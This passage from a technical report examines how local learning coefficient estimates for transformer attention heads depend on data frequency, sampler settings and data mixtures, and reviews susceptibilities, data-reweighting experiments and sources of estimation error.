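This makes a low estimate hard to interpret. Suppose the estimate for a single attention head is 40, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues found on the Pile. It could come from 80 steep directions, with the loss flat in every other direction. It could also come from 31,000 directions with a curvature of about 0.017 each, which is nearly every direction that the head's built-in symmetries don't make flat. The exact coefficient would be 40 in the first case and 15,500 in the second.

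The estimate resembles a count of the directions steeper than γ/nβ, but with a gradual cutoff. Wang and colleagues also tried to count steep directions directly by estimating the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of nonzero curvatures. Half the rank is a lower bound on the exact LLC. They had to decide how small a curvature should count as zero, and often there was no clear gap between large and small values. They tried a fixed cutoff of 500 and a cutoff at seven per cent of the largest curvature. The two gave different curves over training, neither of which matched the known stages, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. The lack of a gap also affects the LLC estimate, because if the curvatures form a continuous range, the threshold has no natural place and any change to nβ or γ changes how many directions count.

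The estimator does recover the true coefficient in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with nothing non-linear in between. Furman and Lau (2024) showed this in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* by comparing estimates with theoretical values. If the quadratic formula is a guide, the directions that matter in those networks must be steep compared with γ/nβ at the settings the paper used.

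### Frequent and rare inputs

The data affect the estimate through the curvatures. Suppose a weight matters only for one kind of input, and that on those inputs alone the loss has curvature b. If they make up a share p of the evaluation data, the curvature of the average loss is pb. The same holds for any subset of the data. With L′ for the loss on the subset and L″ for the loss on the rest,

nβL = (p·nβ) L′ + ((1 − p)·nβ) L″

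The subset thus has weight p·nβ in the posterior, while the pull γ stays the same. Evaluating on the subset alone gives it the full weight nβ. To match that while sampling on all the data, one would have to raise nβ to nβ/p.

The weight's exact contribution is 1/2 whether all the inputs use it or only one in a thousand does, but its estimated contribution shrinks as fewer inputs use it. With b = 100, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate is 0.47 if all the inputs use the weight, 0.30 if a tenth do, and 0.065 if a hundredth do. At one in a thousand it is 0.007, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

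Reweighting the data towards inputs whose loss depends on a weight therefore raises the estimate for that weight. In the two-weight model with training loss 0.9w₁² + 0.1w₂², the estimate for w₂ alone rises from 0.015 on the training data to 0.115 on the rare inputs, although the exact coefficient stays the same. The estimate for the whole model barely changes, from 0.121 to 0.115, even though the exact coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2.

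Many rare patterns can together raise the estimate, even if each adds very little. If 10,000 patterns each depend on a separate weight, each with b = 100 and a share of one in 10,000, they add 0.00075 each to the estimate, or 7.5 in total, compared with 5,000 in total to the exact coefficient. This may be why heads that have memorised many phrases get higher estimates, even though each phrase is rare.

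Frequency may also explain why the induction heads have higher estimates on code. Suppose induction patterns are r times as frequent in code as in the Pile and otherwise affect the loss in the same way. Then every curvature they produce is r times as large, and a head's estimate rises by a factor between 1 and r, which is close to r if most of the directions are gentle and close to 1 if most are steep. One could test this by counting the patterns in both datasets to find r. If a head's estimate rose by more than a factor of r, frequency alone could not be the cause.

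The existing measurements don't show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the Hessian trace of an induction head should be higher on code than on the Pile, but the estimated traces on code were too noisy to test this. Induction patterns in code might also be of a different kind from those in prose, with each one constraining the head's weights more strongly. That would raise the curvatures too, even if the patterns were no more frequent in code.

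### Modes of a sequence distribution

The quadratic formula does not show which patterns in text produce the directions in weight space. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet split the distribution of token sequences into patterns of different sizes, which they call modes, and ask which of them can affect an LLC estimate.

To find the modes, fix a length for the context x and a length for the continuation y. Make a table with one column for each context and one row for each continuation, and enter

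√q(x) · q(y|x)

where q(x) is the frequency of the context and q(y|x) is the probability that y follows it. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, writes the table as a sum of simpler tables. Each of these pairs one weighted list of contexts with one weighted list of continuations, and this pairing is a mode. Its singular value measures its size.

The simplest mode is what Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram, in which x is always followed by y and y never follows anything else. The entry for this pair is √q(x), and every other entry in its row and column is zero. The pair therefore forms a mode by itself, with singular value √q(x). The singular value is 0.01 if x occurs once in 10,000 contexts and 0.001 if it occurs once in a million.

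Real text has few absolute bigrams, but it has many groups of contexts that share a continuation. Chen and Murfet sampled 15,000 documents from the Pile and decomposed the next-token probabilities after two-token contexts that occurred at least ten times. In one of the largest modes, the continuation is almost purely "to", and the contexts include "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". In another, the continuation is a closing bracket, after contexts such as "(ii". They did not weight these contexts by frequency, so a rare context counts as much as a common one. The singular value of the "to" mode is 46.18, and its square, about 2,130, is roughly the number of contexts in the group. Without the frequency weighting, the examples show what kinds of pattern form modes, but not which modes are too rare to affect an estimate.

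If we order the modes by singular value and drop those below some cutoff, the remaining sum may contain negative "probabilities". Chen and Murfet therefore use the valid probability distribution closest to it in KL divergence, among those the remaining modes can express, and call this the effective true distribution. It keeps the broad patterns of the text but loses the fine ones.

Their main theorem extends the bound on paired chains mentioned earlier to the LLC estimates themselves, λ̂ on the original distribution and λ̂ₑ on the effective one. With a constant step size, and apart from terms that become negligible for large samples and batches, the theorem says that with high probability

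|λ̂ − λ̂ₑ| < nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

Four constants describe the network in the region where the chains move:

- A bounds the difference between the gradients of the two losses.
- B bounds the difference between the two losses themselves.
- Q bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights.
- M bounds how fast its gradient changes, so it is at least as large as the largest curvature.

Suppose nβ = 10 and γ = 300. Chen and Murfet consider Q < 10 reasonable, based on gradients reported from large language model training. If M were 20, the bound would be 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would guarantee that the two estimates differ by less than 1.

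### How far the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that A and B are small, which means that the network barely responds to the small modes, and proves that the estimate is then insensitive to them too. Chen and Murfet offer only informal arguments that real networks meet this assumption. A network can memorise only a limited number of bigrams, so once it reaches that limit, no small change of weights will help it learn more. Networks also tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. The argument for a small B is weaker, since it treats all the dropped modes as absolute bigrams. The paper reports no experiment that tests the theorem.

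The bound also requires M < γ/nβ, the same threshold as in the quadratic formula. A direction whose curvature equals this threshold contributes 1/4, half its exact value, so the theorem covers only cases in which every quadratic direction contributes less than that.

Trained networks probably violate this condition. At the Pythia-6.9B settings, it requires M < 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest curvature of 150 for a small image-recognition network. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit close to 150. The gap is much wider for the two-layer transformer, where the settings of Wang and colleagues require M < 6.7 and the largest curvature they found during training was about 5,000.

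The conclusion could still hold where the proof fails. The proof uses only the size of the curvature, so it must allow for the loss pushing the two chains apart. Near a minimum, however, the loss curves upwards and pulls them together if the steps are small enough. The quadratic formula leads to the same qualitative conclusion without any limit on the steepest direction: a weight contributes almost nothing if only a rare pattern depends on it.

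### Restriction to a subset

Chen and Murfet expect changes in the data to affect an estimate through individual modes, but they do not work out what happens on a subset. For an absolute bigram, their definition gives a simple answer. Suppose a subset makes up a share p of the data and contains every occurrence of x. Within the subset, x has frequency q(x)/p, so the singular value rises from √q(x) to

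√(q(x)/p)

If x occurs once in a million contexts and the subset is one per cent of the data, the singular value rises from 0.001 to 0.01. With a cutoff at 0.005, the estimate would exclude this mode on the full data but include it on the subset. The cutoff is invented for illustration, and applying the definition this way is this report's inference, not a result from the paper. The inference agrees with the quadratic formula, since the squared singular value and the curvature both grow by a factor of 1/p.

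How much a pattern's singular value increases on a subset depends on how the pattern is distributed across the data. A pattern that is equally common everywhere keeps the same singular value on any representative subset, and one that never occurs in the subset disappears. Restricting the Pile to legal opinions should therefore increase the singular values of legal phrases, leave those of common grammatical patterns nearly unchanged, and remove programming syntax.

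The effective distribution may also help explain why estimates are stable at checkpoints that are not minima of the loss. Chen and Murfet suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that such a checkpoint may be closer to a minimum of the loss on the modes the network has learned. If so, using a subset of the inputs is risky, because it can raise unlearned modes above the cutoff, and there is no reason to expect the checkpoint to be near a minimum of the loss on those modes.

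### An error or a setting of resolution

For anyone who wants the exact coefficient, this dependence on frequency is a defect. Rescaling the weights changes the estimate but not the exact coefficient. For example, replacing a weight w with 2v quadruples its curvature, which raises the estimate for a direction of curvature 1 from 0.065 to 0.19, although the network computes the same function. The order of two estimates can also be wrong, although Wang and colleagues trust it more than the values. A component with 100 directions of curvature 1 has an exact coefficient of 50 and an estimate of 6.5, while one with 20 directions of curvature 100 has an exact coefficient of 10 and an estimate of 9.4.

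The estimates' dependence on frequency is useful to someone who wants to know which patterns a component's weights are used for. The exact coefficient can be unaffected by frequency, so the contrast between heads on code and on the Pile might disappear if one could compute it exactly. Much of the practical value of the data-refined LLC may come from the estimates being inexact.

Chen and Murfet accordingly describe the inverse temperature β as a control of resolution. Raising it brings rarer bigrams into the estimate, and lowering it leaves only coarser patterns. In the quadratic formula, a pattern whose inputs have curvature b on their own reaches half of its full contribution when its share of the data is

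p = γ / (nβ·b)

For b = 100, this share is 6.7 per cent at nβ = 30 and 0.067 per cent at nβ = 3,000. Only the ratio of γ to nβ matters here, so halving γ has the same effect as doubling nβ. But a smaller γ also lets the draws move further from the checkpoint, where the loss may no longer be quadratic. On this view, an estimate means little unless the reader knows the settings used to produce it.

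### What a sweep over nβ would distinguish

Chen and Murfet note that researchers have hardly studied how β affects estimates for transformers, beyond choosing a workable value. Repeating an estimate at several values of nβ, with γ fixed, would answer some of the questions that a single estimate leaves open. The two hypothetical heads with an estimate of about 40 would separate at once:

| nβ (γ = 200) | 80 directions of curvature 1,000 | 31,000 directions of curvature 0.017 |
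|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 300 | 40 | 385 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 3,150 |
| Exact coefficient | 40 | 15,500 |

Varying nβ can also help explain a low estimate on a subset of inputs. A weight that the chosen inputs never use contributes zero at every nβ, while the contribution of a rarely used weight grows with nβ. For a multigram head on code, the sweep would help to show whether the head's phrases are absent from the code or only rare. It would not show why a weight contributes nothing, because the contribution is zero at every nβ both when the inputs never use the weight and when another weight can cancel its changes.

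A sweep would also test the frequency explanation for the induction heads. If code multiplies all of a head's curvatures by r and changes nothing else, then

λ̂(code, nβ) = λ̂(Pile, r·nβ)

On a logarithmic nβ axis, the two curves would have the same shape and level off at the same height, but the code curve would be shifted to the left. If the code curve levelled off higher, code would have to constrain directions that the Pile leaves free. If the curves had different shapes, that would mean code raises some curvatures more than others, for example because head 1:6 handles symbols differently from names.

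The test has practical limits. A larger nβ requires smaller steps, and so more of them. If the checkpoint is not a minimum on code, a larger nβ also makes the chain more likely to drift to lower loss, which distorts the estimate. If the curvatures have no gap, the curves may keep rising over the whole range the sampler can reach, so that only their shapes and the shift between them are informative. At the published chain lengths, testing five values of nβ for the two induction heads on both datasets would take 16,000 updates at one checkpoint, about a third of the compute used to train the network.

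## How the estimate responds to a small change in the data mixture

One can mix a little of another dataset into the training data and see how the estimate changes. The mixture (1 − h)q + hq′ equals the training distribution q at h = 0 and the evaluation distribution q′ at h = 1. The rate of change at h = 0 can be computed from weights sampled on the training data alone, so one set of samples can predict the effect of small shifts towards many datasets. The prediction becomes less accurate as h grows.

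### The derivative of the estimate

Let L and L′ be the losses on q and q′, and let ΔL = L′ − L. The loss on the mixture is then L + hΔL. If nβ and γ stay fixed, the whole-network estimate changes at the rate

dλ̂/dh = nβ [ ⟨ΔL⟩ − ΔL(w*) ] − (nβ)² Cov(L, ΔL)  at h = 0

The angle brackets denote the average over the local posterior for q, and Cov is the covariance over the same posterior. The covariance is positive if draws with a high training loss also tend to have a high ΔL. This formula is derived here by differentiating the estimator and does not come from a published paper.

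The first term is the effect of scoring the same draws on slightly different data. It equals the cross-scored rise (the rise in the q′ loss over draws from q) minus the ordinary estimate. The second term accounts for how the draws themselves change. Adding some of q′ to the data makes weights with a high ΔL less probable. If those weights also have a high training loss, the average training loss falls, which lowers the estimate.

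We can check this on a single quadratic direction with curvature 1 on q and 10 on q′, using nβ = 30 and γ = 200. The first term is the cross-scored rise minus the ordinary estimate, or 0.652 − 0.065 = 0.587. The second term is −0.077, so the derivative is 0.51. The curvature formula from the previous section, which Ji and colleagues also state, gives the true changes for comparison.

| h | Change predicted by the derivative | True change |
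|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.235 |

The prediction is about 12 per cent too high at h = 0.1 and more than twice the true change at h = 1. For a direction with curvature a on q and b on q′, the true change is

h · (derivative) / [ 1 + h · nβ(b − a)/(nβa + γ) ]

The denominator is above 1 if the new data are steeper in this direction and below 1 if they are flatter. The derivative therefore overstates rises and understates falls, and the error for falls can be much larger. Suppose the curvature is 100 on q and zero on q′ because the weight does not affect the loss on the new data. The derivative is −0.029, but full restriction to q′ lowers the estimate by 0.47, sixteen times as much. The derivative would thus poorly predict how far a multigram head's coefficient falls on code.

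If w* is not a minimum on q′, the q′ loss has a slope there, but this matters less when the shift is small. In the quadratic case, the slope does not affect the derivative, because the draws fall equally on both sides of w*, and its effect on the estimate grows only with h² for small h. In the example, a slope of 0.3 would lower the estimate by 0.003 at h = 0.1 and by 0.11 at h = 1.

As nβ grows with γ fixed, the two terms of the derivative cancel in every direction that curves upwards on the training data. This agrees with the exact theory, in which reweighting such directions leaves the coefficient unchanged.

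### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues study a related quantity, the susceptibility. They choose an observable φ, which is any function of the weights, and measure how its posterior average responds to the change in data:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)  at h = 0

The name comes from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetisation to a weak magnetic field.

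For the whole network, the natural observable φ is the excess training loss, L(w) − L(w*). With this choice, (nβ)²χ equals the second term of the derivative above. The first term is absent because φ remains the loss on q while the posterior shifts towards q′.

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but in an appendix they derive this connection for an observable that changes with h. Because of this difference, the susceptibility and the estimate's rate of change can have opposite signs. In the example, (nβ)²χ is −0.077 while the estimate rises at a rate of 0.51. The signs are always opposite for a single quadratic direction, but they can agree over many directions because the susceptibility gives more weight to steep ones.

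*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss on the changing distribution as the observable. Its formula also keeps only the covariance, with a remainder of order 1/n. If the observable changes with h, this remainder includes the missing first term, which is not necessarily small. In the example, that term is nearly eight times the size of the covariance term.

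### Contributions from single tokens

The loss on q′ is an average over tokens y in their contexts x. Covariance is linear, so the susceptibility is an average too:

χ = average over q′ of χ_xy,  where χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on one token. The first term of the derivative splits in the same way. A program that has sampled weights on the training data can therefore compute the response to any number of datasets by recording the losses of their tokens. The data-refined LLC does not split this way because its posterior depends on all the tokens of q′ together, so each dataset needs its own sampling chains.

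Baker and colleagues checked the decomposition by comparing averages of χ_xy with susceptibilities measured directly on mixtures. Because a tenth of each mixture was new data, the averages should be ten times the direct measurements. The fitted slope was 9.794, and the correlation was 0.958.

Each attention head still needs its own draws. Baker and colleagues report that covering all 384 heads in a single checkpoint costs around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

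When a token's susceptibility is below the average over tokens, changes to a head's weights that make the token less likely tend to raise the training loss, as one would expect if the head helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". An above-average susceptibility, which they call "suppression", may mean that the head favours a different continuation.

### The test on the two-layer transformer

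Baker and colleagues applied the method to the transformer with three million weights, using γ = 300 and, for mixtures, h = 0.1. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for each of the eight heads. They then standardised the columns and ran a principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation.

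| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component is nearly the same for all heads. It is positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the network has learned to divide text into words.

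Part of it may instead come from the estimator. For a head, they compute

−⟨φ ΔL⟩_head + ⟨φ⟩_head ⟨ΔL⟩_all

where the averages marked "head" use draws in which only that head's weights vary, and the last average uses draws in which all the weights vary. This is not a covariance over a single posterior. The last average is the same for every head. It is multiplied by a factor that differs between heads, but standardising the columns removes that factor. Tokens whose loss rises sharply when all the weights vary would then get high values for every head, whatever the individual heads do. Word endings are plausible examples, since an intact network predicts them easily. Taking all three averages from the same head's draws would show how much of the first component remains.

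The second component is small but easier to connect to the network's mechanisms. It is positive for the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head, and negative for all eleven multigram heads. Among tokens, it separates induction patterns from word endings. The same group of heads stood out in all four networks trained from different random starting points, and the result changed little when the researchers redrew the tokens ten times. Since the head labels came from attention patterns and ablation, this is good evidence that the responses to data reflect the heads' roles.

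A single token can also account for part of a head's unusual response to a dataset. On GitHub code, the previous-token head 0:1 has a much more negative susceptibility than the other heads. Baker and colleagues compared it with head 0:0 and found that the space token explained about a third of the gap in their total negative contributions. Spaces made up about 43,000 of the 163,000 tokens in a sample of code, compared with 16,000 for the discussion site Hacker News. A data-refined LLC for code would give one number for the whole dataset, without this breakdown by token.

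The magnitudes are harder to compare between datasets, because the scale of h is arbitrary and a dataset very different from the training data represents a larger change for the same h. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into differences in magnitude. A value near zero can also result from large responses that nearly cancel. For head 0:0 on general web pages, the positive contributions add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. One reason for this near-cancellation may be that web pages already make up about 18 per cent of the Pile.

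The data can also be changed by reweighting a single dataset. Hitchcock and colleagues do this by choosing a property ψ(x) of the inputs and multiplying each input's probability by exp(hψ(x)), up to normalisation. They trained a transformer to predict the movement of colliding particles and used the total collision force as ψ. The attention heads' susceptibility changed from positive to negative as the network learned to handle collisions. The whole network's susceptibility stayed flat, so this change was visible only when the other weights were frozen.

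### Retraining in the direction the susceptibilities indicate

A susceptibility describes how a posterior around trained weights responds to data. *Patterning* tests whether it also predicts what a new network will learn. Put the susceptibilities in a table χ with a row for each head and a column for each token. To first order, a small change dh in the weighting of the tokens changes the posterior averages by χ dh, up to a constant. The smallest reweighting that produces a desired change dμ is then

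dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for tables that have no ordinary one. If the desired change lies along one principal component of the heads, the solution is to reweight tokens along the matching component of the data.

Wang and Murfet used the second component to control the induction circuit. They computed its value, which is strongly negative for induction patterns, for every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text. They multiplied the training loss of tokens with values below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss unchanged for tokens with values above 0, and interpolated the multiplier in between. For each setting, they trained four networks for up to about 20,000 steps, reusing the text.

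| Weight of the selected tokens | Induction heads | Variance share of the second component, first network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, often three | 2.16% |

The intervention is causal evidence that the selected tokens matter for forming the circuit. Removing these tokens also changed the heads' susceptibilities to numbers and word endings, and every reweighted network had a higher loss on the original data than the baseline.

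This experiment does not show that susceptibilities were needed to choose the tokens. Induction patterns are easy to define, and a program that searches for repeated token pairs could remove many of the same tokens. Wang and Murfet do not compare their selection with such a search. Measuring the susceptibilities also required a network that already had an induction circuit, and it took 7.7 billion forward passes, about 500 times the compute used for training.

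The second experiment in *Patterning*, the bracket task described earlier, is closer to the data-refined LLC because it targets the coefficient itself. The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings and compared the three models that best reject wrongly nested strings with the three that do worst. They then added two kinds of string, chosen from those whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups. As mentioned earlier, one of the two predictions may have failed because the change was too large for a linear approximation. The published counts fit this explanation, since almost equal strings, for which the prediction failed, made up about 36 per cent of the new training set, and almost nested strings, for which it held, made up about 18 per cent.

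The missing first term may also explain the failed prediction. The predictions used susceptibilities, which are computed by scoring the draws on the original data, but the coefficients they were meant to predict are computed by scoring the draws on the changed data. The same draws would be enough to compute the first term for each string and check whether including it corrects the failed prediction without worsening the successful one.

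*Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to reward models, networks trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It uses susceptibilities to reweight the pairs, then retrains the model to try to remove biases such as a preference for long answers.

Hitchcock and colleagues made a less obvious prediction and compared their method with simpler ones. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The grids came from a mixture of distributions with occupation probabilities from 0.35 to 0.6. The researchers computed susceptibilities at several of these probabilities, counting only the contribution from cells that must be occupied for a path to exist. The values suggested that a network learns to form such paths more easily from sparser grids. Networks retrained on mixtures that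 favoured sparse grids did learn faster, and those retrained on mixtures that favoured dense grids learned more slowly.

Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient indicated this choice of data as clearly. The closest alternative, the dot product of the loss gradient at a given occupation probability and the loss gradient on the required cells, showed a partly similar pattern.

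## Errors in estimation and how to check for them

The checkpoint w* comes from training on q, so the loss on the evaluation distribution q′ may still have a nonzero gradient at w*. This gradient lowers the estimate, sometimes below zero. Small datasets and the sampler add further errors, some of which can look like real differences between datasets.

### When the loss slopes at the checkpoint

Consider one direction in which the q′ loss has gradient g and curvature a at w*. At a displacement u from w*, the excess loss is gu + ½au². The local posterior is then a Gaussian with variance 1/P, where P = nβa + γ, and its centre lies at u = −nβg/P, on the downhill side of w*. The average excess loss is

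−nβg²/P + ½a [ (nβg/P)² + 1/P ]

and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = nβa/(2P) − ((nβg)²/P) · (1 − nβa/(2P))

The first term is the quadratic formula used earlier, and the second is the error from the slope. With a curvature of 10, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate changes with the gradient as follows.

| Gradient g | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.96 |

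A negative estimate means the sampler found weights with a lower loss than w*. Apart from noise, this cannot happen if w* is a local minimum and the chain stays close to it, so a clearly negative estimate shows that one of these assumptions is false. The loss may slope or curve downwards at w*, or the chain may have escaped to another minimum. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that must represent more features than it has dimensions, and traces its negative estimates to chains that escaped to a different type of solution with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains.

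The estimates in the middle rows of the table are more dangerous because they look normal. At g = 0.35, the estimate is the same as for a direction with no slope and a curvature of 2.9. At g = 0.49, it is the same as for a weight that is unused on the data. A slope can therefore make a component wrongly appear simpler on q′, or unused.

Adding up all the free directions gives a bound on the damage. If the loss is quadratic and no direction curves downwards, the slope lowers the estimate by at most

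(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient over the free weights. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200 this is 4.5‖g‖². The estimates for single heads on the Pile lie between roughly 20 and 50, so a gradient of length 1 would matter little, while one of length 3 could remove up to 40.

Relabelling with another model's predictions carries the greatest risk of error, because training minimises a different loss. Once the two-layer transformer predicts better than the one-layer reference, undoing some of that improvement would lower the relabelled loss. The slope of the relabelled loss therefore probably grows after LM3, which would by itself make the relabelled coefficients fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to lost information. Measuring the gradient at the same checkpoints would show how much of it is due to the slope. Relabelling with the checkpoint's own predictions avoids the problem.

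A second estimator can help to detect a slope. Takio and Suzuki describe a method of Watanabe's that does not use the loss at w*. It compares the average loss ⟨L⟩ at two settings of nβ, here called B₁ and B₂:

λ̂₂ = ( ⟨L⟩₁ − ⟨L⟩₂ ) / ( 1/B₁ − 1/B₂ )

For the direction in the table, with B₁ = 30 and B₂ = 60, the two-setting estimate is 0.23 without a slope and 0.52 at g = 1. The slope raises this estimate but lowers the usual one. At a quadratic minimum, the two-setting estimate cannot exceed the usual estimate at B₁. If it does, w* is probably not a minimum on q′. Takio and Suzuki warn that the method is very sensitive to the chosen settings, so it is better suited to checking the usual estimate than to replacing it.

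### Small and unusual datasets

Even if w* minimises the loss on the whole of q′, it does not minimise the loss on a finite sample from q′. The sample's gradient differs slightly from the gradient on q′, so the chain overfits the sample. If the model's probabilities are correct, the gradient of a single prediction has variance equal to the curvature a, and the average over N independent predictions has variance a/N. Substituting this into the formula for the slope shows that the estimate falls by at most a fraction 2nβ/N. Keeping the error within ten per cent therefore takes 600 predictions at nβ = 30 and 60,000 at nβ = 3,000.

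A single text of 1,024 tokens may not be enough, because the predictions in a text are not independent. If a network cannot predict a character's surname, it makes related errors each time the name appears. The effective N therefore lies between the number of texts and the number of predictions. Chains also need many texts. Baker and colleagues' settings for whole datasets are 200 draws with batches of 64, so one chain uses 12,800 texts and would pass through a subset of 1,000 texts about thirteen times.

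Batch noise pushes the estimate in the other direction. The error in each small batch's gradient acts as extra noise on top of the noise that the sampler adds on purpose. If the batch gradient of a weight has variance s², the variance of the draws grows by a factor of about

1 + η(nβ)²s²/4

and the estimate grows with it. At the settings of Wang and colleagues the factor is 1 + 0.225s². Suppose s² is 0.04 when the loss averages all the predictions in each text. The estimate is then about one per cent too high. If only ten predictions per text count, s² could be a hundred times larger, and the estimate would be 90 per cent too high.

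The loss at w* also adds noise, because the estimator multiplies any error in it by nβ. Suppose the average loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single batch of 64 texts then gives the loss at w* to within about 0.06, which becomes an error of about 1.9 in the estimate. Evaluating w* on several thousand texts makes this error negligible and needs only forward passes.

**Averaging over selected tokens.** A language model's loss usually averages over the K − 1 predictions in each text. Baker and colleagues point out that this changes the effective inverse temperature from β to β/(K − 1). With nβ = 30, the local posterior gives the data only as much weight as 30 single predictions, which is less than 3% of one text.

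This convention matters when q′ contains only selected tokens. Suppose each text has ten closing brackets among its 1,023 predictions. A program can divide the brackets' total loss by ten or by 1,023, and dividing by ten makes the loss about a hundred times larger. For a direction whose curvature is 100 on the brackets alone, the estimate is 0.47 when the divisor is ten and 0.064 when it is 1,023, with the same inputs, weights and stated nβ. Readers therefore can't interpret a comparison between brackets and whole texts unless they know which divisor was used.

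If the number of selected tokens varies between texts, the order of averaging also matters, because it changes the evaluation distribution. Suppose the selected tokens are brackets. If we average within each text first, a bracket in a two-bracket text gets 25 times the weight of one in a fifty-bracket text. Pooling all the brackets before averaging gives them equal weight.

**Tokeniser coverage.** The two-layer transformer's tokeniser has a small vocabulary, cut down from the 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, an earlier language model. It splits text that this vocabulary covers poorly into many short fragments. Predicting these fragments depends partly on how the tokeniser splits words, and the network may have seen few similar sequences in training, so w* is less likely to be near a minimum. If the same few fragments recur, the inputs also vary less, which is one of the three causes of a low coefficient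 identified earlier. Counting the distinct tokens and the tokens per character in each dataset would show whether two datasets are comparable in this respect.

### Errors from the step size

SGLD's finite steps add an error that the quadratic formula leaves out. For a quadratic direction, the draws have variance

1 / [ P(1 − ηP/4) ]

instead of 1/P, and the chain is unstable if ηP exceeds 4. With η = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this happens at a curvature of about 127, far below the network's largest curvature of about 5,000. The chains of Wang and colleagues still gave finite estimates, presumably because the loss stops being quadratic further from w*. In such steep directions, the recorded losses would then depend on the shape of the loss some distance from w* more than on its curvature there.

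This error can exaggerate differences between datasets. Suppose code doubled a direction's curvature from 50 to 100. An exact sampler's estimate would rise by six per cent, from 0.44 to 0.47, but the SGLD estimate at these settings would triple from 0.77 to 2.3, far above the exact value of 1/2. The earlier test of the frequency explanation, which compares a head's rise on code with the rise in induction patterns, therefore works only if the step size is small enough. Halving η and repeating the estimate is a simple way to check whether it is.

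### Accuracy where the true coefficient is known

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known from recent theorems. A single matrix can compute any function that such a network computes, but the network has much more degeneracy. The samplers were plain SGLD, two versions that adapt each weight's step size (based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam), and two that add momentum.

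Hitchcock and Hoogland tested networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights at "special" minima, the most degenerate ones. At "generic" minima, they could test only networks with about 10,000 weights, because the exact coefficient takes too long to compute for larger networks. They based each estimate on the last 5,000 steps of a single 50,000-step chain.

Every sampler had a step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. The momentum samplers did best on the small networks, but the adaptive ones overtook them at special minima as the networks grew.

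SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but consistently too low at special, more degenerate ones. Both adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at generic minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Restricting the data usually adds degeneracy, so if SGLD behaves the same way when the data change, it will exaggerate how far the data-refined LLC falls on a subset. This remains a conjecture because the benchmark changed the networks and not the data.

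Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often pairs of estimates were in the right order. The adaptive samplers again did best over a wide range of step sizes, and they ordered the networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This somewhat supports Wang and colleagues' view that the order of estimates is more reliable than their values. But the networks in the benchmark differ in width and depth, so their true coefficients are often far apart and easy to order. Comparing two similar heads, or one head on two datasets, is harder.

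The benchmark also uses different settings from the transformer experiments. With its γ of 1 and nβ of about 72,000, a direction counts for half its exact value when its curvature is 0.000014. In the transformer experiments that curvature is 6.7, nearly half a million times higher. Accuracy in the benchmark is therefore no evidence that estimates for transformers are close to the exact coefficient. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other models have, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge.

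They repeated part of the comparison on an attention head in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, where the true coefficient is unknown. With RMSProp, the curves over training agreed better across step sizes, and the recorded losses had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version stopped returning numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Most measurements on the two-layer transformer, including those of Baker and colleagues, used plain SGLD.

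### Evidence from larger models and a critical toy study

For large language models, the best available check is to compare the LLC with another quantity that should depend on it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. A network with a low LLC should tolerate coarser rounding, because its weights need less precision. For Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they estimated the LLC at many training checkpoints with the RMSProp version of SGLD, and found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

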